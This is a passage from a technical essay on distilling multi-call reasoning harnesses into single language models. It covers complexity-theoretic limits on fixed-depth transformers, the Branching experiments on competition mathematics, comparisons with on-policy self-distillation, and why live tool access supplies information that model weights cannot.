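The conjecture still appears to be open in December 2026, although complexity theory is changing quickly. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the result provides no technique for separating traditional classes such as NL and TC⁰. Researchers have also made progress on circuits without majority gates, which are weaker than TC⁰ circuits. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) builds on an OpenAI result that broke a four-decade-old barrier.

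A day after Fortnow's post, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) predicted in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. The same post also gives a reason to be careful with widely held beliefs. Many of Aaronson's colleagues had been extremely confident that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices, was 2, but OpenAI proved that it is 9/4. If NL turned out to be contained in TC⁰, the theorem would no longer rule anything out, but the experimental results would still hold.

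Even if the conjecture is true, the theorem rules out only a student that is right about every graph of every size. A student could still be right about nearly all the graphs that occur in practice, and about every small graph. There are $2^{20}$, or about a million, ways to draw one-way edges between five nodes, so a network could memorize the answers.

The theorem also applies to a student with far more parameters than the model in the harness, as long as the student's number of layers is fixed and its parameter count grows no faster than a power of the input length. The student fails because it lacks enough successive steps, which additional layers can supply. According to Gai and colleagues, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can solve the path problem if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. A few layers can combine known paths into paths up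 to twice as long, so about 20 doublings are enough for a million nodes.

A longer chain of thought also lets the student take more steps. For a graph with a million nodes, the table has $10^{12}$ entries, so with $c = 1$ the short chain has about 40 tokens, but a path may pass through nearly all the nodes. A student that can write more could list each node as it finds it, as the harness does. Gai and colleagues cite several related results, including work by Li and others in 2026 on how long chains can carry out standard algorithms such as graph search. Mirtaheri and others proved, under another standard conjecture, that a single long chain can solve a connection problem that a majority vote over many short chains cannot.

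The theorem doesn't cover the students in the Sokoban experiments, which wrote out whole searches. Those chains grow with the number of positions searched, not with its logarithm. With enough room to write, the students should have been able to represent the search, so they may have failed to learn it. The theorem establishes a version of the capacity claim only for students that must answer almost at once.

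In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied models that absorb their own chains of thought rather than a harness. Their work helps separate what a network can represent from what it can learn. One task was to decide whether the number of ones at a few unknown positions in a string is odd or even. They proved that a transformer can learn to do this in a single pass if training removes the written steps gradually. On other tasks, whether the model could learn to work without the steps depended on both the task and the training method, even when it learned easily with the steps written out. They also warn that absorbing a procedure can unexpectedly harm a model's other abilities.

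### Branching on competition mathematics

To see whether the pattern holds for an ordinary language model, Gai and colleagues used Qwen3-1.7B with a harness called Branching. It arranges calls in a tree. At the bottom, the model solves the problem several times independently. At each level above, a call reads a group of solutions and writes a new one, until a single solution is left at the top. No verifier takes part. If each call reads $d$ solutions and the tree has $L$ levels above the bottom, the number of calls is

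$$1 + d + d^2 + \dots + d^L.$$

For $d = 4$ and $L = 3$ this is $1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85$.

They ran the harness on 1,500 competition problems, kept the runs with a correct final answer, and trained the same model to write the entire run in one reply. On 500 other problems, the untrained model scored about 31%, the harness with 85 calls 43.6%, and the students levelled off near 36%. The best students therefore kept about

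$$\frac{36 - 31}{43.6 - 31} \approx 0.40$$

of the largest harness gain. The retained share for the 85-call tree itself must be lower, because students collapsed when they trained on trees with three levels. The 36% presumably comes from smaller trees. With 500 problems, each score is also uncertain by about four points either way.

With small trees, the student recovered most of the harness's gain. As the trees grew, the harness kept improving but the student did not. Raising the LoRA rank, which adds trainable weights, increased the score by only 2.2 points. A student with 4 billion parameters overtook the teacher, but a model of that size is normally better at mathematics even before training. Its improvement over its own untrained score would therefore be a better measure of what it learned from the harness.

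An experiment with a stronger model met a more practical obstacle, the length of the runs. QED-Nano is a 4B model trained specifically to write olympiad proofs. Its own harness raises its score on one set of proofs from 40.0% to 56.9%, but uses about 22 times as many tokens. Gai and colleagues instead ran the model in Branching on 300 problems. Trees with five to seven calls gave no clear gain. A tree with 40 calls gave a clear gain, but its runs were about 1.4 million tokens long, and the model's context window holds 262,000. A student model could not have fit such a run in its context, let alone learned to produce one. This limit applies to copying complete runs, and a method that trains on something shorter might avoid it.

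### Why some students succeed

Zhao and colleagues did use something shorter, and their students overtook the harness on both classification tasks. Their experiments differ from Branching in nearly every respect:

| | Branching | OPHSD |
|---|---|---|
| Model and student | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
| Calls per problem | 3 to 85 | 2 |
| What the student writes | The whole run | An ordinary answer |
| Room to reason | Extended thinking switched off | Up to 8,192 tokens |
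| Training | Copying the teacher's text | Corrections to the student's own text |
| Use of correct answers | To discard failed runs | To prepare what the teacher reads |

The number of calls a harness makes almost certainly affects how well a student model of the same size can absorb it. In the Branching experiments, which kept the model and training method fixed, students did well with small trees and badly with large ones. A two-call harness is at the easy end of that range.

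A related limit is the number of tokens the student can write. The plan-solve student can write two-thirds as many tokens as its harness, so it can make a plan and carry it out in one reply. If each call in an 85-call tree produced 1,000 tokens, its student would have to fit 85,000 tokens of work into one reply or find a shorter way to the answer. The theorem doesn't rule out Zhao and colleagues' results, because plan-solve involves no long search and its student can write a long answer.

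The training method may matter just as much, since the mismatch that on-policy distillation avoids is worse for long answers. Gai and colleagues defend copying by citing a proof that it is the best method when the student's capacity does not limit it. But they conclude that capacity is the constraint, and they cite other papers showing that copying can fail in that case. By their argument, then, a student of the same size might do better with on-policy training.

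Correct answers also helped Zhao and colleagues' students, and GRPO, using correct answers alone, had beaten the harness on the classification tasks. Gai and colleagues used correct answers only to discard failed runs, so their students never learned from a problem that the harness couldn't solve. Harness Annealing's students had another advantage, since they learned from runs by GPT-5.5 and kept their search tools.

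No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time. A useful test would train Qwen3-1.7B on-policy with the 85-call tree as its teacher, without reference solutions, and vary the maximum answer length. If the student still levelled off near 36% when allowed long answers, the case for a capacity limit would be much stronger.

### Information that training cannot supply

So far the student has had everything it needed in its prompt or its training data, and the difficulty was to compute the answer. A harness with live tools also supplies information that is in neither. Suppose that a shop has an item in stock on 70% of days, and a customer asks whether it is there today. The prompt is the same on both kinds of day, so the model's distribution over answers is the same too. If it answers yes with probability $a$, its chance of being right is

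$$0.7a + 0.3(1-a) \le 0.7.$$

A harness that checks the stock list can be right every time, but a model without access to the list can't. A larger model or a longer chain of thought wouldn't remove this limit, which doesn't depend on any conjecture. Zhao and colleagues likewise describe their method as a recipe for "internalizing scaffolded reasoning, not fabricating external access".

Frequent training only shortens the delay. If the shop trained the model every night on that day's stock list, its weights would still not include a sale made the next morning. The same applies to any fact that nobody knows when training ends, such as the result of next week's election. Once the result is out, a search tool can find it within minutes, but the weights won't contain it until the model is trained again.

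Program output may or may not contain information the model lacks. If the prompt contains a complete program and all its inputs, the output follows from the text. The obstacle is then computation, and a model could work out the output without running the program, given enough tokens. But if the program reads a clock, a private file or a hidden set of tests, its output contains information the model doesn't have.
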